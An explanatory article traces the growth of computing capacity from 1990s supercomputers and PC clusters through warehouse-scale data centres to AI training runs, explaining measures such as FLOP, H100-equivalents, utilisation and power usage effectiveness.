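# The growth of computing capacity in data centres and AI training since the 1990s

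## How computing capacity and training runs are measured

A data centre is a building or campus that houses computers and the power supply, cooling and network links that keep them running. Since the 1990s, research laboratories, internet companies and AI developers have gathered computers into ever larger installations. The largest AI site operating in November 2026 was one that Amazon built at New Carlisle, Indiana, for the AI developer Anthropic. It could supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

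The computation used to train a single AI model has grown faster than data centres have. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and hardware, estimates in *Trends in AI* that it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 for leading language models. Much of the recent record relies on Epoch AI's estimates because chip makers and AI developers disclose exact figures only occasionally.

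Four measures of computing are easy to confuse. The work in one training run is a total, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of non-integer numbers. The speed of one site is a rate, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The world's installed stock is the combined speed of all the AI chips delivered so far, and the quarterly flow is the speed that chips sold in a quarter add to that stock. Authors write "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the rate, though not always consistently, and some express the total as a rate multiplied by a time. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 model, gives training totals in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

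### Precision and the H100-equivalent

A chip's speed depends on how many binary digits (bits) it uses for each number. Going from 16 bits to 8 makes the numbers less precise and roughly doubles the operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of 989.4 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, according to *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice the 8-bit speed, 3,958 trillion. That figure applies to "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. In *Methodology*, Epoch AI halves the data-sheet figure because, to its knowledge, most frontier training runs don't use sparsity.

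Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit performance, without sparsity, by the H100's 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, and Nvidia's older A100 as about a third of one.

H100-equivalents measure theoretical peak speed. Chips run below that peak when they wait for data from memory or from other chips, and the shortfall depends on the job. It is largest when developers run finished models as "agents" that work through long tasks. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for such work, taking memory and chip-to-chip links into account, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents therefore indicate fairly well how much training a fleet of chips could do, but are less reliable for estimating how many users it could serve.

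### Stock, flow and growth rates

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, estimates the cumulative stock of specialised AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The count covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It includes chips that customers have received but not yet switched on, as well as chips that owners have retired.

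Epoch AI tracks the computing capacity added each quarter by listing sales by chip type. Its estimates for the third quarter of 2024 add up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Two years later, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in one quarter in Google's TPUs alone.

Stock and flow can grow at different rates. In 2025 the world stock tripled, while newly installed capacity was 2.7 times that of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. When a stock triples in a year, two-thirds of it is new by the end of that year, so leaving out retirements has little effect on the estimate, and a fall in sales would not shrink the stock. If sales were the same every quarter, capacity would keep rising, but by a smaller percentage each time.

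Growth rates are given as either a doubling time or a yearly growth factor. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year, so a doubling time of nine months gives 2^(12/9), or about 2.5. A quantity that grows g-fold a year doubles every 12 × log 2 / log g months, so fivefold yearly growth means a doubling every 5.2 months. Some sources use "orders of magnitude", or factors of ten, and fivefold growth is 0.7 of an order of magnitude. Small differences in doubling time make a large difference after a few years, as the table shows with Epoch AI's current estimates. Epoch AI dates the record for a single site from August 2024. The figures in the last column are calculated and are not forecasts.

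| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth if sustained for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.7 years | 1.49× | 3.3× |
| Capacity of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 9 months | 2.5× | 16× |
| Capacity of the largest single site, since August 2024 | 7 months | 3.3× | 35× |
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× | 125× |

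### Training and inference

Training sets a language model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers it contains. The developer feeds the model text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce tokens in response to a question, and it leaves the parameters unchanged. Developers train each version of a model once, but inference continues for as long as people use it.

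Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) divides training into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict a vast body of text, and post-training, in which the developer tunes it to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding. Published totals for training compute often cover only pre-training. Epoch AI's database records later fine-tuning in a separate column. No total for a finished model includes the failed attempts and small experiments that came before it.

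### Two ways to estimate training compute

For a language model of the usual kind, the standard estimate from the model's design is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, adding four more. The GPT-3 paper used this method and ignored the "attention" step, which relates tokens to one another, because it typically took less than 10% of the total. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, still calls the rule the standard approximation.

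Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's paper, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Meta reports the same figure. Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter for each token, so the model could process about 47 trillion tokens before inference used as much computation as pre-training.

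Two details can make the estimate wrong. Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network, so the formula should include only the parameters active for each token. Some papers also count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation instead of two, which halves their totals. Training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the model's size. *UberWeb* lists two models with 8 billion parameters each. A Llama model trained on 15 trillion tokens used 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, while Qwen3-8B, trained on 36 trillion, used 1.7 × 10²⁴.

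When a developer keeps the design secret, the hardware offers another route:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each with a 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, might run at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. It would perform 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶), or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, eight times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

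Utilisation is the least reliable number in that product. It is the share of peak speed that goes into the operations the model strictly requires. Chips lose the rest waiting for data or for one another, or repeating calculations whose results they had no room to store. The "GPU utilisation" that monitoring software displays is a different measure, which can stay high while a chip mostly waits on its memory (*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, 2026). Epoch AI, in *Estimation*, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs, and Meta reached 38–43% with Llama 3.1 405B. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes pre-training on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, gives 21% in steady operation and 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included. At 21%, the 90-day run above would come to about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The choice of precision matters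 as much. Using the H100's 8-bit peak instead of its 16-bit one, with utilisation still at 40%, would give a total of about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilisation. It grades each entry in its database by the width of a 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within 10 and "speculative" within 31. OpenAI's GPT-4 is graded "speculative" because the estimate depends on second-hand reports of the hardware and the training time. These margins are wide for comparing two rival models, but they matter less for the long-term trend. On a curve that rises fivefold a year, a threefold error is equivalent to about eight months of growth, and a 31-fold error to about two years.

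### Power

Companies often announce a site's size in megawatts or gigawatts, but the figure can refer to several things. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or 1,275 watts including its share of the rest of the server. Epoch AI adds 14% for computing equipment outside the AI servers to get about 1,450 watts of IT power, the electrical power that a site's computing equipment can draw. Total facility power also includes cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of total facility power to IT power.

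PUE also has two versions. The usual one is based on energy use over a year, and Google's data centres averaged 1.09 in 2025. The other is based on peak power, because a site must have enough for the hottest afternoon, when the cooling works hardest. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 at hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large data centres for their own services and for rent) and 1.4 elsewhere. The 100,000 H100s in the worked example would need 70 megawatts by the chips' specification, about 145 megawatts of IT power, and 174 to 203 megawatts for the whole facility.

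Announcements seldom specify whether a capacity figure is IT power or facility power. OpenAI disclosed that its computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% chance that these figures are IT power; if they are facility power, the true IT figures are lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. For most individual sites, Epoch AI has to estimate IT power from permits, company statements or satellite images of cooling equipment, and it expects these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

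Power is also an imperfect stand-in for speed, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose between nine- and tenfold in gigawatts over those two years, but about 17-fold in H100-equivalents. Rankings can change with the unit too. New Carlisle leads in IT power, but the largest known site by computing capacity is Elon Musk's SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents on 946 megawatts.

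### A large site and a large training run

A data centre's capacity limits how much work it can do in a given time, but its operator may divide that capacity among many jobs and customers, so the size of a site does not determine the size of the models trained there. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on at most 16,000 of the 24,000 chips in a cluster. OpenAI used about half of its capacity in 2025 for inference and half for research and training, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of the company's research capacity in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

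According to a mid-2026 figure from Epoch AI, the largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 comes from the company now called SpaceXAI. Colossus 2 would repeat that run in about five days if all of it could work on a single job at 40% of its peak 8-bit performance.

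## 1993–2004: supercomputers, clusters of cheap PCs and the first server farms

In the 1990s two groups of buyers wanted many processors in one room. National laboratories wanted to finish very large simulations sooner, and they paid for specially engineered supercomputers. Internet companies had to answer millions of small, unrelated requests, and from the middle of the decade some used racks of ordinary computers. AI data centres draw on both. A training run resembles a simulation because its chips must keep exchanging results, but the buildings and much of the cost-cutting came from the internet companies.

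### What the TOP500 list measures

The best long record of large computers is the TOP500, a ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers that has appeared twice a year since June 1993. Hans Meuer, one of its founders, had earlier counted supercomputers. That worked while "supercomputer" meant a vector machine from one of a few makers, such as Cray. Vector machines apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. By the end of the 1980s, smaller vector machines and massively parallel ones were also on sale, and a count gave them all the same weight. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, explain that they decided to rank a fixed number of machines by a single measured speed.

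That speed comes from Linpack, a program that solves a dense system of n linear equations in n unknowns ("dense" means that hardly any coefficients are zero). The standard method takes about (2/3)n³ + 2n² operations. The operator chooses n, usually large enough to fill the machine's memory, times the run and divides the operation count from the formula by the running time. With a million unknowns the count is 6.7 × 10¹⁷, which a machine sustaining 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (one petaflop/s) would finish in about 11 minutes. The rules forbid algorithms that need fewer operations, because dividing the formula's count by their shorter running time would overstate the machine's speed.

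Linpack keeps a machine's arithmetic units busy and makes few demands on its memory, so most scientific programs run more slowly than it does. Strohmaier and colleagues measured the gap using winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for outstanding performance on a real application. From 1993 to 2014, the winning programs ran, on average, at half the Linpack speed of that year's fastest machine. The two series grew at nearly the same rate, 1.85-fold and 1.89-fold a year, which is good evidence that Linpack measures the trend accurately even if it overstates speed on real applications.

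Other tests give very different absolute numbers. LineShine, the Chinese machine that has led the list since June 2026, reaches 2.198 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) on Linpack but only 0.022 exaflop/s on HPCG, a test that depends more on memory, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). Using lower-precision numbers raises the score. El Capitan, the fastest American machine, reaches 1.8 exaflop/s on Linpack, which uses 64-bit numbers, and 16.7 exaflop/s on a version that also uses shorter ones. Simple division therefore can't convert a TOP500 score into H100-equivalents, which assume 8-bit numbers.

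### From gigaflops to exaflops

The CM-5 at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with 1,024 processors, led the first TOP500 list in June 1993 at 59.7 billion FLOP/s. In June 1997 ASCI Red became the first machine to pass one trillion FLOP/s (one teraflop/s), scoring 1.068 teraflop/s. The US Department of Energy paid for it through a defence computing programme, which TOP500 credits with opening a new source of funds just as vector machines were declining. Intel built ASCI Red from more than 7,000 Pentium Pro processors, the same chips it sold for PCs, connected by a custom network.

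Japan's Earth Simulator took the older approach, using 5,120 purpose-built vector processors. In June 2002 it scored 35.86 teraflop/s, nearly five times as much as the previous leader, and it stayed at the top for five lists. IBM's BlueGene/L overtook it in November 2004 with 70.72 teraflop/s.

Individual records came in jumps like these, but speeds across the list as a whole rose steadily. Until 2008 they grew 1.91-fold a year, doubling every 13 months. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 18 months, would have given 1.59-fold growth. Strohmaier and colleagues explain the difference using a sample of new machines that had only standard processors. Speed per processor chip grew 1.45-fold a year and the number of chips per machine grew 1.29-fold, for combined growth of 1.87-fold. After 2008 chips improved at the same pace, but their number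 grew only 1.07-fold a year. This reduced combined growth to 1.55-fold, the same rate they found for the last machine on the list. The slowdown cut the increase in speed over 11 years from about a thousandfold to about a hundredfold.

The table extends the comparison to the latest list. Its opening values come from Simon (2025), in *Exponential Technologies*. The 2013 values come mainly from TOP500's *Highlights* (2014), and the 2026 values come from Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The growth rates are calculated from these end points.

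| Linpack speed | June 1993 | November 2013 | November 2026 | Growth per year, 1993–2013 | Growth per year, 2013–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 machines | 1.17 teraflop/s | 250 petaflop/s | 19.57 exaflop/s | 1.82× | 1.40× |
| Fastest machine | 59.7 gigaflop/s | 33.9 petaflop/s | 2.198 exaflop/s | 1.91× | 1.38× |
| 500th machine | 0.42 gigaflop/s | 118 teraflop/s | 2.86 petaflop/s | 1.85× | 1.28× |

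The total grew 1.64-fold a year over the whole 33 years, but growth slowed considerably partway through. The Next Platform (2019) dates the slowdown to June 2008 for the 500th machine and June 2013 for the total. Growth did not recover when the economy did, although some observers had first blamed the recession.

In 2019 Strohmaier himself attributed the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. Until about 2005 engineers could shrink transistors and run them faster without using more power. Then leaking current made the chips overheat, and manufacturers added more processing cores to each chip instead of making the cores faster. Many programs gain less from extra cores than from faster ones, so commercial buyers, who own most of the machines near the bottom of the list, got less for their money and bought smaller systems or postponed the purchase. National laboratories saved for an extra year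 or two and bought larger systems, which kept the total rising until 2013. This account is compatible with the earlier finding that growth in speed per chip never slowed on Linpack, because the change was in how many chips customers thought worth buying.

Power was also a constraint. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, reports that the largest power draw on the TOP500 list rose from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to 17.8 in 2017. A laboratory that is already using all the power its building can supply has to construct a new building or wait for more efficient chips.

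Strohmaier told a conference in 2024 not to expect a ten-exaflop/s machine by 2030, according to HPCwire's *ISC 2024 Takeaways* (2024). That forecast still looks plausible after LineShine, because the record will reach ten exaflop/s in 2031 if it keeps growing at the rate it has since 2013.

Only 27 machines on the newest list are new, which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number ever "by a wide margin"; before 2012, about 190 machines changed with each edition. The list's editors connect this with the growth of AI sites, and ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) adds that the companies building them have made memory and other components hard to buy. The growth of AI sites may well explain the recent shortage of new machines, but it can't explain the slowdown that began in 2008, long before AI companies bought chips on this scale.

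Owners of AI sites also rarely submit their machines, although Microsoft's Eagle is in seventh place. The list has become a record of scientific computing and omits most of the largest concentrations of chips. Simon, one of its editors, estimated very roughly that all 500 machines, with their storage and infrastructure, drew about one gigawatt in 2025, although in his slides he also quotes 4.6 gigawatts from a report on cryptocurrency mining. By his own estimate, the entire list needed about as much power as the New Carlisle site alone can now supply to its computing equipment.

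### Clusters of ordinary computers

Supercomputer makers needed time to design a machine around each new processor. Anderson, Culler and Patterson, at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out in *A Case for NOW* (1995) that parallel supercomputers reached customers one to two years later than workstations with equivalent processors. Workstations also sold in much larger numbers, which spread their design costs over more machines. The three researchers proposed connecting complete workstations through a fast switched network and writing software that let the machines share work.

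The Network of Workstations grew to 100 Sun computers. In June 1997 it was among the first clusters to enter the TOP500, in 344th place, with about 10 gigaflop/s, a hundredth of ASCI Red's score. It was also the test bed for a search engine whose developers turned it into a company, Inktomi, in 1996. Web search suited a cluster better than Linpack did, because the machines could work on separate parts of the index with little communication.

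In 1994, Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker built a still cheaper machine at NASA by connecting 16 PCs with Intel 486 processors over ordinary Ethernet. It ran the free operating system Linux. They called it Beowulf, and the name came to mean any cluster of cheap PCs running free software. A research group could assemble such a cluster from parts sold in shops and replace the processors when better ones appeared.

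In 1997, *Pentium Pro Inside*, by Warren, Salmon and colleagues, compared ASCI Red with two clusters of 16 PCs each, all using the same type of processor. On a program that simulates the motion of particles under gravity, ASCI Red reached 430 gigaflop/s, far more than either cluster could. But the clusters cost only about $50 per million FLOP/s delivered, compared with more than $100 for ASCI Red, which cost roughly $50 million in total. The program could run well on a slow network because its processors exchanged data sparingly. A program that exchanged data at every step would have left the PCs waiting, and for such programs ASCI Red's custom network was worth its price.

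Faster networks gradually widened the range of work that clusters could do. In 2003 Virginia Tech built one from 1,100 Apple desktop computers for about $5.2 million, not counting the building or the labour of the students who helped assemble it. It ranked third on the TOP500 with 10.3 teraflop/s, more than a quarter of the speed of the Earth Simulator, which had cost several hundred million dollars. By mid-2004 clusters made up more than half of the list.

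### Google's design

Internet companies had more reason than laboratories to buy cheap machines, because their work was easier to divide among many computers. *Web Search for a Planet* (Barroso, Dean and Hölzle, 2003) describes how Google ran its search engine on more than 15,000 PCs. An average query read hundreds of megabytes of data and took tens of billions of processor cycles, too much for one PC to handle quickly. Google split the index into shards, each covering a random selection of web pages, and stored copies of each shard on a pool of PCs. A query went to one PC in each pool. These PCs searched at the same time and returned lists of matching pages, which another program merged and ranked. A second group of PCs then fetched the titles and extracts for the results page.

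The copies let Google answer more queries at once and made the failure of a PC almost harmless. When one stopped responding, the software that distributed queries sent them to the other PCs in its pool, and the pool lost only that machine's share of its capacity until someone repaired it. If each PC fails once in three years, a fleet of 15,000 has about 14 failures a day. More reliable hardware would have reduced the number of failures but not eliminated them, so Google needed the software anyway. With it, Google gained little by paying for redundant power supplies or high-quality components.

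Barroso, Dean and Hölzle compared the price of a rack of PCs with that of a large server. In late 2002 a rack of 88 PCs, with a total of 176 processors and 176 gigabytes of memory, cost about $278,000. A large server with eight processors of the same speed and 64 gigabytes of memory cost about $758,000, or 60 times as much per processor. The large server let all its processors share one memory, which some databases needed but web search did not. The comparison also leaves out the cost of programmers' time. Google could spread that cost over thousands of machines, whereas a company with ten servers might have found the expensive hardware cheaper overall.

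Google extended the method from search to other large jobs. Its MapReduce system divided a computation into small tasks and reassigned any that a failed machine had left unfinished. Dean and Ghemawat (2004) tested it by sorting a terabyte of data and killing 200 of the 1,746 worker processes a few minutes into the run. The job took 5% longer than usual. Similar failures would have stopped a tightly coupled simulation, in which every processor needs results from others, and the operators would have had to restart it from its last saved state.

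Racks of cheap PCs used a lot of electricity and gave off a lot of heat. A Google rack drew about 10 kilowatts, or 400 watts per square foot, while commercial data centres of the time could typically handle 70 to 150. Power and cooling cost about $1,500 a month for each rack, compared with $7,700 a month for the hardware when its price was spread over three years. At those prices, operations per dollar mattered more than operations per watt, but a company that filled a building with such racks had to consider both.

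### Where the world's computing capacity was

Supercomputers and server farms held only a small part of all computing capacity. Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, estimated the total for 1986 to 2007. They used statistics on how many devices of each kind were in use, from pocket calculators and game consoles to supercomputers, and multiplied each number by the typical performance of a device of that kind and age. To add up different devices, they converted performance to instructions per second. An instruction is one basic step of a program and need not be arithmetic.

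The capacity of general-purpose computers grew by 58% a year, doubling every 18 months, and reached 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second in 2007. PCs provided about two-thirds of it, game consoles a quarter, mobile phones 6%, servers and mainframes about 3%, and supercomputers 0.3%. At least 96% of the capacity was therefore outside data centres, and probably more, since many servers were in offices.

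Servers and mainframes held 17% of the estimated computing capacity in 1986. Their share fell even as companies built the first server farms, because households and offices bought PCs faster still. The figures describe what the machines could have done running nonstop. Since PCs sat idle most of the day while servers worked around the clock, servers must have done a larger share of the actual computing. The estimate also excludes graphics processors and other specialised chips, whose capacity grew by 83% a year, according to Hilbert and López.

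Computing capacity has since become more concentrated. Colossus 2 alone has a peak of about 3 × 10²¹ operations per second at 8 bits, more than 400 times the 2007 figure for all the world's general-purpose computers. An 8-bit operation is not equivalent to an instruction, but the site would still be ahead even if the conversion were off by a large factor.

### The first dispute over electricity

The growth of the internet soon raised the question of how much electricity it used. In *The Internet Begins with Coal* (1999), a report for a group funded by the coal industry, the consultant Mark Mills calculated that the internet accounted for 8% of US electricity consumption, and all computers and related equipment for 13%. In a *Forbes* article that May, *Dig More Coal: The PCs Are Coming*, he and Peter Huber predicted that within a decade the digital economy would use half of the country's electricity.

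Mills had multiplied estimated numbers of PCs, routers and servers by the power he thought each one needed. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, who had been measuring the power use of office equipment for years, checked each of his inputs in *Initial Comments on "The Internet Begins with Coal"* (1999). Mills had allowed about 1,000 watts for a typical PC and its peripherals, but a PC and monitor of the time drew less than 200. After correcting this and similar errors, Koomey's group found that the equipment Mills had counted used about 1% of US electricity, an eighth of his figure.

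In a fuller survey, *Electricity Used by Office Equipment and Network Equipment in the U.S.* (2001), Kawamoto, Koomey and colleagues estimated that this equipment used 74 terawatt-hours a year, or about 2% of the national total. Including telecommunications equipment and electronics manufacturing raised the share to 3%. This was still well below Mills's 8%, even though it covered more than his "internet" category.

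Data centres had to be studied separately because utilities were receiving requests for very large connections. Jennifer Mitchell-Jackson, then a graduate student at Berkeley, obtained meter readings from a working data centre, which neither side had. *Data Center Power Requirements* (Mitchell-Jackson, Koomey and colleagues, 2003) explains why published estimates had been too high. Engineers added up the maximum ratings printed on the equipment, then added safety margins and backup systems, and analysts assumed that every room was full. Real servers drew much less than their ratings, and much of the floor was empty. In a related paper, the group concluded that US data centres required less than 500 megawatts in 2000. Drawing 500 megawatts all year would have used about 0.12% of US electricity.

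Huber and Mills's forecast was wrong by a wide margin. Data centres used about 2% of US electricity in 2010. Their critics were right about the measurements, and the mistakes they identified are still easy to make. The power an operator requests from a utility, the power a building is designed to supply and the power its computers draw can differ several-fold.

### Hardware forecasts for human-level AI

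Some researchers thought that the growth of computing would also determine when machines matched human intelligence. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued this in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). He started with the retina because engineers had written programs that did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs roughly 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching all of it would take about 10¹⁴. Moravec extrapolated the price of computing and predicted that cheap machines would reach this level in the 2020s.

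The philosopher Nick Bostrom based his estimate on the connections between nerve cells instead. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) he assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at each synapse and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to about 10¹⁷ operations per second. He treated this as an upper bound and Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower bound. Starting from the fastest supercomputers of the day and a doubling time of 12 to 18 months, he expected hardware to reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. He argued that superhuman AI was likely within the first third of the 21st century.

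Both estimates of the brain's computing power rest on uncertain assumptions. Moravec's assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computation per unit of volume as the retina, and that programmers could imitate it as efficiently. Bostrom's assumes that every signal at a synapse matters to the computation. The estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, but computing capacity that doubles every year grows that much in only ten years.

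Bostrom's hardware dates were good, according to the TOP500 list. BlueGene/L passed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in June 2005, at 136.8 teraflop/s, and Summit passed 10¹⁷ in June 2018, at 122.3 petaflop/s. Neither machine had a program that used this speed to produce general intelligence. The prize-winning application on BlueGene/L in 2005 simulated how a material solidifies.

The main objection to such forecasts from the start was that a fast computer does nothing without a program, and nobody knew how to write one that thought like a person. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in *One Half of a Manifesto* (2000) that software did not follow Moore's law and tended to become slower and more bloated as machines improved.

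Moravec and Bostrom had anticipated the objection. Moravec replied that AI programs had improved whenever researchers got faster computers. Between 1960 and 1990, he wrote, the machines available to a single AI project had stayed at about a million instructions per second, because falling prices were used to give more people their own computers. His best example was chess, where programs had improved steadily with processing speed until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. But chess has fixed rules and a clear way to search for good moves, so it is weak evidence about tasks that had no such method. Bostrom relied more on neuroscience. He argued that if researchers could learn how the brain's networks are organised and how they learn, they could copy that design instead of inventing one, and faster hardware would let them test their ideas. His forecast therefore depended on progress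 in neuroscience and learning methods as well as on computing speed, and the hardware trend gave no basis for dating that progress.

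## 2005–2018: warehouse-sized data centres and their electricity use

After Dennard scaling ended around 2005, anyone who needed much more computing had to run more processor cores at once. Internet companies did so in data centres the size of warehouses. Data centre electricity use barely rose for most of the 2010s, although many analysts had expected it to rise almost as fast as the demand for computing.

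### Why processors stopped getting faster

A transistor is a switch. Each time it turns on or off, it has to charge or discharge a small capacitance (a capacity to hold electric charge) in itself and its wiring. The power it uses for switching is

P = α × C × V² × f,

where C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency (the number of steps the chip takes per second) and α the fraction of steps in which the transistor switches.

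In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed that if engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and lower the voltage by the same factor, the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. Capacitance falls by a factor of k and the frequency can rise by k, so the power per transistor, which is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, changes by (1/k) × (1/k²) × k, or 1/k². This reduction is offset by the k² times as many transistors that fit into the same area. With k at about 1.4, typical for one generation, a chip could have twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast without getting hotter.

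Dennard scaling ended because the supply voltage could not keep falling. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, and the supply voltage has to stay well above that threshold for the transistor to switch quickly. Lowering the threshold makes the transistor leak more current when it is off, roughly ten times as much for every tenth of a volt. Supply voltages had fallen from 5 volts in the early 1990s to a little over 1 volt by 2005, which left little room to lower them further. At a fixed voltage, shrinking a transistor's length and width by a factor of 1.4 and raising the frequency by the same factor doubles the heat from a given area of the chip. If the frequency stays the same, the heat still rises by a factor of 1.4.

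Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz version of its Pentium 4 in 2004 and began selling PC processors with two cores the next year. Two slower cores can do more work per watt than one fast core. A core that runs 15% slower can use a lower voltage, and if the voltage also drops by 15%, its switching power falls to 61% (0.85³) of the original. Two such cores draw 1.23 times the power of the original core and do up to 1.7 times the work. They reach 1.7 times only if programmers can divide the work between them, as internet companies already did with their users' requests.

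### The building as one computer

Barroso and Hölzle (2009), in *The Datacenter as a Computer*, described the largest of the new sites as warehouse-scale computers. An older data centre typically housed many small systems that belonged to different departments or customers and interacted little. A warehouse-scale computer belongs to one company, which uses a few standard types of server and the same basic software throughout. Large numbers of its servers work together on a service such as web search. Barroso added in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2011) that a common design lets the company move servers from one service to another when its priorities change.

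The three main costs of such a site are servers, which last a few years; the building and its power and cooling equipment, which last much longer; and electricity, which is a continuous expense. The table illustrates these costs for a site whose IT equipment runs at a full load of 10 megawatts, with cooling and other overhead using another 10 megawatts. The electricity price of 7.4 cents per kilowatt-hour is the US data-centre average for 2006, calculated from totals in *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* (Brown, Masanet and colleagues, 2007). The other inputs are assumed round numbers, and the table leaves out interest, staff and external network links.

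| Cost | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 40,000 at $2,000 each, replaced after 4 years | $20 million |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | $12 per watt of IT power, used for 12 years | $10 million |
| Electricity | 20 megawatts at 7.4 cents per kilowatt-hour | $13 million |

In this example, buying electricity at half the price would save $6.5 million a year. Cutting the overhead from 10 megawatts to 2 would save $5.2 million a year, and the owner could also buy less cooling equipment. An owner who filled only half the building would still pay its full $10 million cost, doubling the building cost per server. A large company could avoid this by moving work from elsewhere into the empty space.

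A company with tens of thousands of servers could also spread the cost of designing a better cooling system or a cheaper server across all of them. Software that detected failures and installed programs on 1,000 identical machines could do the same for 50,000, so staff numbers grew more slowly than server numbers. Large internet companies had a stronger motive to save electricity, too. Brown and colleagues found that in many organisations one department bought the servers and another paid the electricity bill, so the buyers gained nothing by choosing efficient machines. A company that designed its own servers and buildings could weigh the cost of equipment against the cost of the electricity it would use.

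Google, for example, chose The Dalles, Oregon, for a site that opened in 2006, partly because electricity there was cheap. The town lies on the Columbia River beside a hydroelectric dam with a capacity of about 1.8 gigawatts, and aluminium smelters had already come to the region for the same reason. The town also had land and access to fibre-optic cables. Few of Google's users lived nearby, but sending them search results over long distances cost less than building transmission lines to carry the electricity closer to them.

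*Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010* (Koomey, 2011) estimated that Google had about 25,000 servers in 2000, 350,000 in 2005 and 900,000 in 2010. Koomey called these figures "educated guesswork", although he adjusted the 2010 figure to fit an upper limit on electricity use that Google had given him. By this estimate, Google's data centres together drew about 220 megawatts in 2010, less than 1% of the world total for data centres and roughly a fifth of what New Carlisle can now supply to its computing equipment.

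### Why companies did not build one giant site

Online services respond more slowly when users are far from the data centre. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal takes 40 milliseconds to cross 4,000 kilometres and return. A web page that requires ten such exchanges in sequence would take 0.4 seconds longer to load, however fast the servers were. Companies therefore kept popular material in smaller sites near their users and sent heavier processing to the large data centres.

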